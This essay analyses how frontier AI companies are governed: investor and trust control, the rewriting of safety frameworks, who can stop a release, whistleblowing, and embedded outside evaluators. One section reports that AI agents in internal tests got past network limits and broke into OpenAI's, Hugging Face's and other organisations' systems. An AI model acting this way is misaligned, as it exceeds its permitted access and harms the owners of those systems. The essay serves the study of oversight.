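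Fried and Reiter see a general danger in guardians whom investors can't remove. Such guardians may impose almost any cost on investors, who will then look for another way to fight back. If the investors succeed, the mission may be worse off than if the guardians had done nothing. Giving investors the power to dismiss the guardians makes such a fight less likely, but it also makes the guardians reluctant to do anything investors strongly oppose. Fried regards that reluctance as an advantage, but it is a serious defect if the guardians are wanted mainly for the rare occasion when safety would cost investors a fortune.

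OpenAI in 2023 fits the first half of the argument well. Investors couldn't vote out the non-profit's directors, but after the directors fired Sam Altman, which investors hated, his opponents lost their board seats. Fried adds that many researchers who cared about safety later left, so the attempt to make OpenAI safer probably made it less safe.

That conclusion is open to doubt. If the review was right that safety did not prompt the dismissal, the crisis is poor evidence about what happens when guardians defend safety. Employees also did at least as much as investors to reverse the decision. The fair comparison is with an OpenAI that no non-profit controlled, which might have been less cautious from the start. The non-profit's control still mattered in 2025, when it gave the attorneys general a reason to intervene and a basis for demanding a committee that could halt releases.

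Fried thinks the restructuring left the basic problem unsolved. The foundation's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were, and although Fried doesn't expect the current directors to do anything drastic, their successors might. Gioino adds that Altman selected the current board. So for the next few years, the more likely failure at OpenAI is that the foundation never uses its powers.

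Fried prefers Anthropic's trust to OpenAI's foundation because, under the terms in force when he and Reiter wrote, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. He expects trustees who know this to push the company in their direction without going too far. No public dispute has tested that expectation. The listing has weakened one of its assumptions, because the trustees now have more reason to worry about the founders and staff than about outside investors.

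The trust's designers accept part of the criticism. Morley and colleagues, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers, call the trust a modest experiment and the stockholders' override a failsafe. Anthropic argued that a new kind of governance rarely works perfectly the first time, so somebody must be able to correct it, but that correcting it should become harder as AI grows more powerful. The company also expected few conflicts between commercial success and safety, which it thought usually supported each other, and expected the trust to deal mainly with extreme events.

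The supermajority requirement is a better defence than Fried and Reiter's argument implies. If ending the trust took 80% of the votes, to use an invented figure, a group with just over 20% could save it. The trustees could then defy most investors as long as they kept that group's support. The requirement is a weaker defence against the founders if Mowshowitz is right that the founders need only the employees' help.

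Trustees can also be useful without winning a confrontation, since choosing careful directors may lead to better decisions years before anyone considers a dismissal. In 2023 Anthropic suggested, for example, that the trust could make managers protect models against states instead of putting speed to market first. Yet in February 2026 the company's security standard still didn't cover attacks by the most capable states. This doesn't prove that the trustees failed, because stopping such attacks may have been impossible in the time available, but outsiders could judge the trustees by results of this kind.

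According to Gioino, only three companies, including an ice cream company, have ever given guardians the power to override investors in a for-profit business. Three cases are too few to show how often a danger occurs, though they can show that it is real. It may be more telling that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI and founded their own AI companies, chose not to have guardians.

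### Employees and the need for money

Employees can override a company's board even when its structure gives them no vote. OpenAI's staff did so in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them jobs and the directors could not replace them. They may have acted out of loyalty, confidence in Altman or fear for their jobs. Shares can add a financial motive. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $4 million and expects a six-month delay to cut their value by a tenth. Waiting would cost the engineer $400,000, while the harm from an accident would fall almost entirely on other people.

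Anthropic's founders have far more at stake. When the company filed its prospectus, it expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which would have made each founder's shares worth about $21 billion. A delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost each founder about $2 billion, or about $400 million after giving away the 80% they have pledged. The pledges therefore weaken their personal motive to hurry, although a founder who cares about the charities receiving the money still has a reason to keep the share price up.

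Staff can also strengthen a cautious board. If many engineers would resign over the release of a dangerous model, a chief executive who wanted to release it would have the same problem OpenAI's directors had in 2023. Anthropic's Class E shares give employees a small formal role as well. Whether that role helps the trustees or the founders depends on what employees think of the particular dispute.

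Investors can influence a company without voting by refusing to buy its shares or by paying less for them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some to do this. OpenAI's history shows how strong this pressure can be. It created a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed money, and gave the same reason five years later for trying to end the non-profit's control. Fried told Gioino that nobody had ever chosen OpenAI's structure as the best one available. OpenAI had adapted its original design each time it needed more capital.

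A company that investors badly want to own has more power to bargain over who controls it. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. It listed two months later with that control in place. Investors elsewhere have accepted similar terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over the first three years after listing, so buyers haven't obviously suffered from their lack of votes.

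This bargaining power may not last. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, by Mowshowitz's account, but had committed to spending several times that on computing power. A developer that must keep raising money can't ignore its investors, however few votes they have, and a bad year could force it to offer them better terms. Fried wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI found that its structure lowered its share price and asked the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement. They could refuse, so a promise to a public official is in that respect harder to escape than an arrangement that a company and its investors can change themselves.

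## Whether a company's safety promises can bind it

Most promises about AI safety appear in safety frameworks, which each developer writes for itself and can usually rewrite. No attorney general enforces these promises. A framework can still change what a company does, but how much depends partly on the kind of promises it contains.

### Commitments, goals and recommendations

Readers can easily mistake one kind of statement for another, because a single policy may contain several.

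| Kind of statement | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | The company can't cancel it alone, and somebody else can enforce it | OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general |
| Conditional commitment | The company will act if a stated condition holds | Anthropic's promise to delay certain models while it has a clear lead |
| Public goal | The company will try, and will report whether it succeeded | Anthropic's plan to improve its internal search for ways around its filters |
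| Recommendation to others | The company thinks every developer should do it, but won't promise to do it alone | Anthropic's advice to reach roughly SL4 before models automate AI research |

Anthropic promises to keep its present protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, but this promise isn't binding because Anthropic could remove it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

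### When a promise becomes expensive

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has promised to hold back any model with inadequate safeguards, and that withdrawing the promise would cost it $3 billion in lost trust, staff and customers. The promise then holds only for delays that cost less than $3 billion. If a repair takes a month and costs $500 million in sales, the developer keeps its word. If the repair takes six months and a rival is close behind, waiting might cost $8 billion, and the developer would be $5 billion better off rewriting its policy.

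The most expensive delays are often the most important, because a more capable model usually earns more and can do more damage. A close rival makes waiting more expensive without making the model any safer. The promise still does some good, because without it the developer might have refused even a delay costing $1 billion.

Rewriting a policy is also easier to defend than breaking it. A company that changes a rule first can say it has learned from experience, and this may be true, since a rule written years ahead is likely to contain mistakes. But outsiders often can't tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or doing what is convenient. Anthropic raised this doubt when, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard covers.

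### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed. Anthropic's policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the policy's 2025 version, Anthropic applied the same test to storing a model as to deploying it.

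Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the American government to act. Williams and Freund point out that this clause was in a footnote and made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

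Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. It dropped the earlier promise to pause and turned the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if its rivals were lax. The new one starts from looser safeguards, which Anthropic tightens if its rivals are strict or it has a clear lead. The starting point matters a lot when nobody knows how careful the rivals are.

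In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) described a problem of collective action, in which no company can get the result it wants by acting alone. The reasoning in the policy has four steps:

1. The total risk depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful will set the pace.
3. The developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the outcome.
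4. A promise to pause regardless of what others do could therefore make the world less safe.

Anthropic added practical reasons: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the federal government had shown little interest in regulation, and no company could reach the highest levels of security without help. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

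The first step is hard to dispute, but the second and third depend on the circumstances. If the nearest rival is equally careful, a pause hurts the company without making the world less safe. A developer with a four-month lead could pause for three months, use the time to study the model it already has, and still be ahead. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The argument is strong against a promise to stop for as long as it takes, whatever anyone else does, but much weaker against a promise of a short delay. Any developer that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can also make the argument, even if that belief is wrong.

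Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real, but think Anthropic could have promised more. For example, it could have set a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing a model above some level of capability. They also think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have led others to act.

### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

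*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is a long personal defence of the change. Karnofsky led the rewrite at Anthropic and had helped develop the original idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Karnofsky's most important complaint is that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have badly damaged the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done the public little good. Staff therefore felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions. This is useful firsthand evidence of the pressure, but it doesn't establish that the pressure changed any finding.

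Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting many departments to work on jailbreaks, users' tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The policy also led Anthropic to concentrate its security work on measures such as limits on outgoing data, perhaps drawing effort away from ordinary improvements. The next levels were so demanding that staff seemed to have a choice between ambitious measures that were unlikely to succeed and small improvements. Karnofsky concluded that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

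A pause might not have alarmed the public either. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can neither make a good case that a model is safe nor show that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of weapons misuse was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

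Anthropic could have relieved the pressure on the people who judge the risk while keeping its promise to pause, by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. But no well-established organisation yet does this work, as Anthropic says of outside review in general.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

A company that replaces its safety policy with a better one can still break a promise by doing so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz devoted the first half of a two-part response to this issue, subtitled "A Matter of Trust". By Mowshowitz's account, the commitments Anthropic abandoned included one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz also notes that Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

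Readers who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong were often harsher. One recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company in advance. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that there were surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, and that the original proposals had included escape clauses. A third commenter complained that hardly anyone had mentioned the financial conflicts of interest, including Karnofsky's own through marriage.

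The sharpest exchange was about what counts as a commitment. One participant argued that the old text had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that whether Anthropic could change the text was a separate question. A critic answered that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. This slightly overstates the point, because a company faces consequences for publicly withdrawing a promise. But a reader of the old policy could easily have thought those consequences were more serious than they were, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

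Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of the change but became more favourable. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused under the old policy anyway, and preferred that it withdraw the promise openly rather than keep one it would abandon when tested. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally. They still worry that other developers will withdraw similar promises without publishing such reports.

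### Three situations under the current policy

Version 3.4 was still the current policy when Anthropic updated its website on December 2, 2026. Two of the policy's three clauses about competitors can require a delay, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that helps amateurs make a pathogen but doesn't cross that threshold, like the one in the six-month example, would trigger neither clause. Anthropic's unconditional promise to maintain its present protections would still apply, though Williams and Freund found it unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't keep that promise.

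If Anthropic has a highly capable model but can't yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, what it must do depends on its rivals.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and deployment until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a rival were ten months behind and the repair took six months, Anthropic would probably have to wait for most or all of the repair. If the rival were four months behind, it is unclear whether the duty would arise, because the policy doesn't define "soon". Even if it did arise, it could end before the repair was finished.

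If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained, Anthropic must delay until it can match or exceed their overall protection.

Suppose Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one careless. The first clause doesn't apply because Anthropic has no lead. The second applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, and one isn't. The third might apply if the careful rival had introduced a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic would then have to make a "significant effort" to match it, but under the clause this won't necessarily involve a delay. So the competitor clauses don't require Anthropic to wait in this situation.

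The same is true if Anthropic doesn't know how careful a rival is, because the second clause requires strong evidence. Developers reveal so little about their security and internal tests that Anthropic may usually not know.

The policy does allow Anthropic to wait. Since April 2026 it has said that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the clauses don't cover, which Anthropic called a clarification of a freedom it already had. If Anthropic thinks that the industry's models pose a high risk, and justifies continuing partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and explain the benefits. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The trustees could refuse, so this is a stronger check than the promise to consider a pause.

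### A threshold crossed and a voluntary pause

The clauses soon became relevant in practice. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, according to a document dated a day earlier.

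Anthropic can meet the threshold if AI progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, plausibly because models are doing much of the research. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, or ninefold together. At double the pace, two years of progress happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

It is hard to tell whether this has happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76 instead of 81. Most of the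 relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

The November announcement gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Crossing a similar threshold could have led to a pause under the old policy, but under the new one it leads mainly to security projects, monitoring and reports. Anthropic also announced that it had met the threshold without waiting for a finished model to meet it. But its research may really have accelerated since July, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to tell investors about such a change.

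The announcement probably didn't create a duty to delay. OpenAI was almost level with Anthropic, so clear evidence of a lead would be hard to find. There is also little public evidence that every relevant rival can show its risks are contained.

Yet *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause nine months earlier, and the competitor clauses do not seem to have required this pause. This is good evidence that a developer can show restraint without a prior commitment. But a pause in general release is much narrower than a pause in development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing down but calls stopping or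 pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Since no promise required the pause, Anthropic also seems free to end it at any time.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 is closer to Anthropic's old policy, because it starts from strict safeguards and allows exceptions. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has produced a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

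For a company level with one careless rival, OpenAI's promise is stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it has met the conditions for relaxing them, and suspicion of a rival isn't enough. It must also remain more protective than the rival, but weak safeguards would satisfy that requirement if the rival had almost none. OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has increased.

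Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser. It recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them, and says Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others follow similar rules. It doesn't specify how many others, or what Google DeepMind would do if only some of them did. All three companies make some protections depend on what their rivals do, but only OpenAI sets out a test it must pass before lowering a safeguard.

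### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, scored the published text of 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and gave one company zero for measurable security thresholds. Its researchers drew the criteria from risk management in industries where accidents can be disastrous. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

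Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks.

These scores measure what companies' policies say, not how the companies behave. A careful company with a vague policy would score badly, while a company could earn marks for a precise promise and withdraw it the next month. The totals also depend on how the researchers chose and weighted the criteria, so a gap of a few points between two companies means little. The low scores across the industry are harder to dismiss. The study came before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so its score for Anthropic applies to the old version.

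### What could make a promise hold

A law can stop a company from breaking its promises but may leave it free to change them. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it can revise the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A million-dollar penalty would do little to deter a company if a delay would cost it billions. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so the state may be unable to enforce everything in the company's voluntary policy. A law that specified the safeguards itself would be much harder to escape. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to press harder for regulation, and Amodei's November essay does propose laws requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of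 development.

A contract lets another party enforce a promise, but that party has to want it kept. A customer waiting for a new model would gladly release the developer from a promise to delay it, whereas an attorney general has more reason to insist. A developer could also put money at risk. If the company in the earlier example had agreed to forfeit $10 billion for releasing a model without outside approval, it would accept the delay, which would cost $8 billion. But the penalty would bind the company just as firmly if the rule turned out to be a bad one, which is Karnofsky's objection to rigid commitments.

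Outside review can make it harder for a company to misjudge its own compliance. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, gives the trust a veto over its choice of reviewer, and provides for a roughly annual check on whether it has followed its main procedures. METR was able to disagree publicly about the threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review, but METR could disclose the removals. These arrangements do not give reviewers the power to stop a release or a change to the policy.

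Reputation probably explains most of the effect that voluntary promises have had so far. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Public goals work similarly, because missing them is embarrassing. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached the goal on October 6. However, Anthropic chose the target and judged the result itself, and it had been moderately confident of succeeding from the start.

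Reputation also binds a company less once it has withdrawn a promise. The company in the earlier example kept its promise through any delay that cost less than $3 billion, because withdrawing the promise would have cost it that much in lost trust. After one withdrawal, fewer people will rely on its next promise, so withdrawing that one might cost only $1 billion.

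## Who inside or outside a company can stop a decision

A promise to wait offers little protection unless somebody can make the company keep it when waiting becomes inconvenient. Many people in and around a frontier developer can influence such a decision, but few can settle it. They can have four kinds of power. People have the power to know if they see the evidence while the decision is still open, and the power to object if someone with authority has to consider what they say. The power to delay lets them hold up a decision for a limited time, and the power to stop lets them block it unless a superior overrules them. In the six-month example, a manager who can demand two more weeks of testing can delay the release, but two weeks isn't long enough to repair the safeguards.

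The table sets out these powers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Where a cell names no company, it applies to all three.

| Who | Know | Object | Delay | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Anything they ask to see | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic's decides jointly with the responsible officer, and Google's management can overrule Google DeepMind's |
| Board (Alphabet's, for Google DeepMind) | Mostly what executives report | Yes | Yes | Yes, by instructing or replacing the chief executive |
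| Safety committee or similar body | OpenAI: some evaluators' full findings. Anthropic: briefings to its trust. Google DeepMind: the safety case for a release | Yes | Yes, where a decision needs its approval | OpenAI: can halt a release. Anthropic: the trust can refuse approval in one kind of case. Google DeepMind: can refuse general release of some models |
| Responsible officer | Anthropic: the full risk report and staff complaints. OpenAI: an advisory group of staff reviews the evidence. Google DeepMind: internal councils do this work | Yes | Anthropic: yes | Anthropic: shares the final decision. OpenAI: the group can only recommend |
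| Internal audit | Records, usually after the decision | In its findings | No | No |
| Ordinary staff | Depends on their project; at Anthropic, at least 200 also read the full risk report | Through internal channels or to the authorities | Only by refusing to work | Only by threatening to leave in large numbers |
| Outside evaluator | Anthropic: almost as much as its own risk staff. OpenAI: an agreed selection. Google DeepMind: what Google gave METR in early 2026 | In published reports, after redaction | No | No |
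| Regulator | California: confidential summaries. European Union: documents and access on request | Yes | European Union: can restrict a model's sale | European Union: can have a model withdrawn from its market. California: can only seek penalties |

The European Commission has the strongest outside power in the table, but that power is limited to the European market, so it doesn't cover a model that a company trains and uses internally in California.

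### Safety officers and committees

Under the policy that Anthropic adopted in July 2026, the chief executive and one employee, the responsible scaling officer, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. Before they decide, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust promptly receive the report and the internal criticism, but usually after the decision.

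The policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If both must agree to a release, the officer can block it. But if the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses, the officer may lose that power after using it once. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and interprets its unclear passages, so the same person helps to write the rules and to judge whether anyone has broken them.

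At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees those leaders and can halt a release. The committee is more independent than any employee could be, but it can act only on the information it receives, and much of that comes from the managers it is supposed to check.

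Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts the case for its safety. The body can therefore block a release, but it is part of Google, so employees who think it decided wrongly have no outside trust or foundation to turn to.

Auditors usually review a decision after a company has made it. Anthropic's yearly outside check covers procedure, not results, so a reviewer could find that the company followed every required step and still made a badly wrong decision.

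### Two months to understand a warning

The power to stop is no use to people who don't know there is anything to stop. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past limits on their network access and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, summarise the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established. Together with the two companies' disclosures, they give this sequence:

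- In May, OpenAI engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic but did not understand its wider significance.
- In July, an audit at OpenAI revealed that significance.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.
- After that, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems.

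On this account, nobody overruled a warning. The engineers who saw the traffic did not recognise how serious it was, so executives and committees had little reason to use their powers. Pausing tests also does little good unless someone uses the pause to find the cause. OpenAI rebuilt a service the agents had been using, and the behaviour returned within days of the tests restarting. Anthropic found its own incidents only after a competitor's disclosure gave it a reason to look.

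A company could rely less on one engineer's judgement by automatically halting a test whenever unexplained traffic appears, until someone explains it. This would waste a lot of testing time if most alarms were false. For example, a hypothetical 30 alarms a month, each halting tests for four hours, would stop testing for 120 hours, about a sixth of the month. Staff would soon want to raise the threshold for halting a test, and they might be right, but they would at least have to make that decision openly, before they knew which alarm was serious.

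Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, concluded in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model before its release would not have helped either, because the trouble arose much earlier. It argues that outsiders need to see training, internal use, the company's monitoring and its response to bad behaviour.

### What protects someone who objects

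Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. If a complaint concerns the responsible scaling officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter, even on complaints it could not substantiate. The process is for breaches of the policy, so it does not cover an employee's concern that the policy itself is too weak.

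Employment contracts can also keep people quiet. In a non-disparagement clause, a person promises, usually when leaving a company, not to criticise it. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign one risked losing their vested shares. Anthropic now promises not to impose such clauses in a way that discourages people from raising safety concerns in public, and not to forbid anyone from revealing that a clause exists.

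California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. Other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, but releasing a dangerous model may not violate any law. In August 2026, the European Union began protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act. None of these laws clearly protects someone who takes confidential evidence to a newspaper or an outside research group.

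Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. On October 8 they published a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two of its advisory bodies, in which they denied mishandling sensitive information and said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI answered that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns.

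Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers without knowing what the researchers shared. Many OpenAI employees may not know either, and people who are unsure what they're allowed to discuss will probably say less. The dismissals could therefore discourage objections even if OpenAI was right.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before speaking out. Huamani (2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. In the resignation post, Coxon accused them of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any equity would have vested, and the post had over 115 million views within about a day.

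Giving up the shares made it hard to dismiss the warning as self-interested. But objecting this way is expensive, and an employee with a family to support might have waited the two months or never spoken. Whistleblower law would have given Coxon little protection, because the complaint was about the direction of the whole industry, not one violation. Within days Dario Amodei called for slower progress and promised to admit outside evaluators. The publicity may have contributed, though Amodei could already have been planning this. Coxon gained an enormous audience but lost all access to new evidence, and Anthropic lost an internal critic.

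### Evaluators inside the building

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer, close to an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. The six METR employees have company equipment, desks, and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Five days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published a review under older terms that gave Anthropic the right to block publication entirely, though it did not ask for any redactions.

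METR published the first results from its closer access to Anthropic on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

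In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning themselves.

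In September, Sam Altman had also promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The programme announced on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It covers four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks, its staff can examine a handful of models and selected tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. OpenAI also approves the staff, sees the report in advance and can request redactions.

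Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

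There are also limits on what Apollo may publish from those conversations. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported concern among Nightingale's researchers that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

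OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, but no evaluator at either company can delay a release. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the events of May to July involved agents in internal training and tests. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the evidence bypasses managers and reaches people with the power to act on it.

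For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside organization, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.

### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

Amodei cited banking, in which government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The comparison is fair with respect to access, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that it leaves out most of what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot punish its supervisor by withholding payment. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who can only work inside the company and publish findings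 has none of these powers.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, which partly answers the complaint about money. But unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiner, Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, for that reason and because it has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid because the field is small, and nearly everyone able to judge the work knows somebody who does it.

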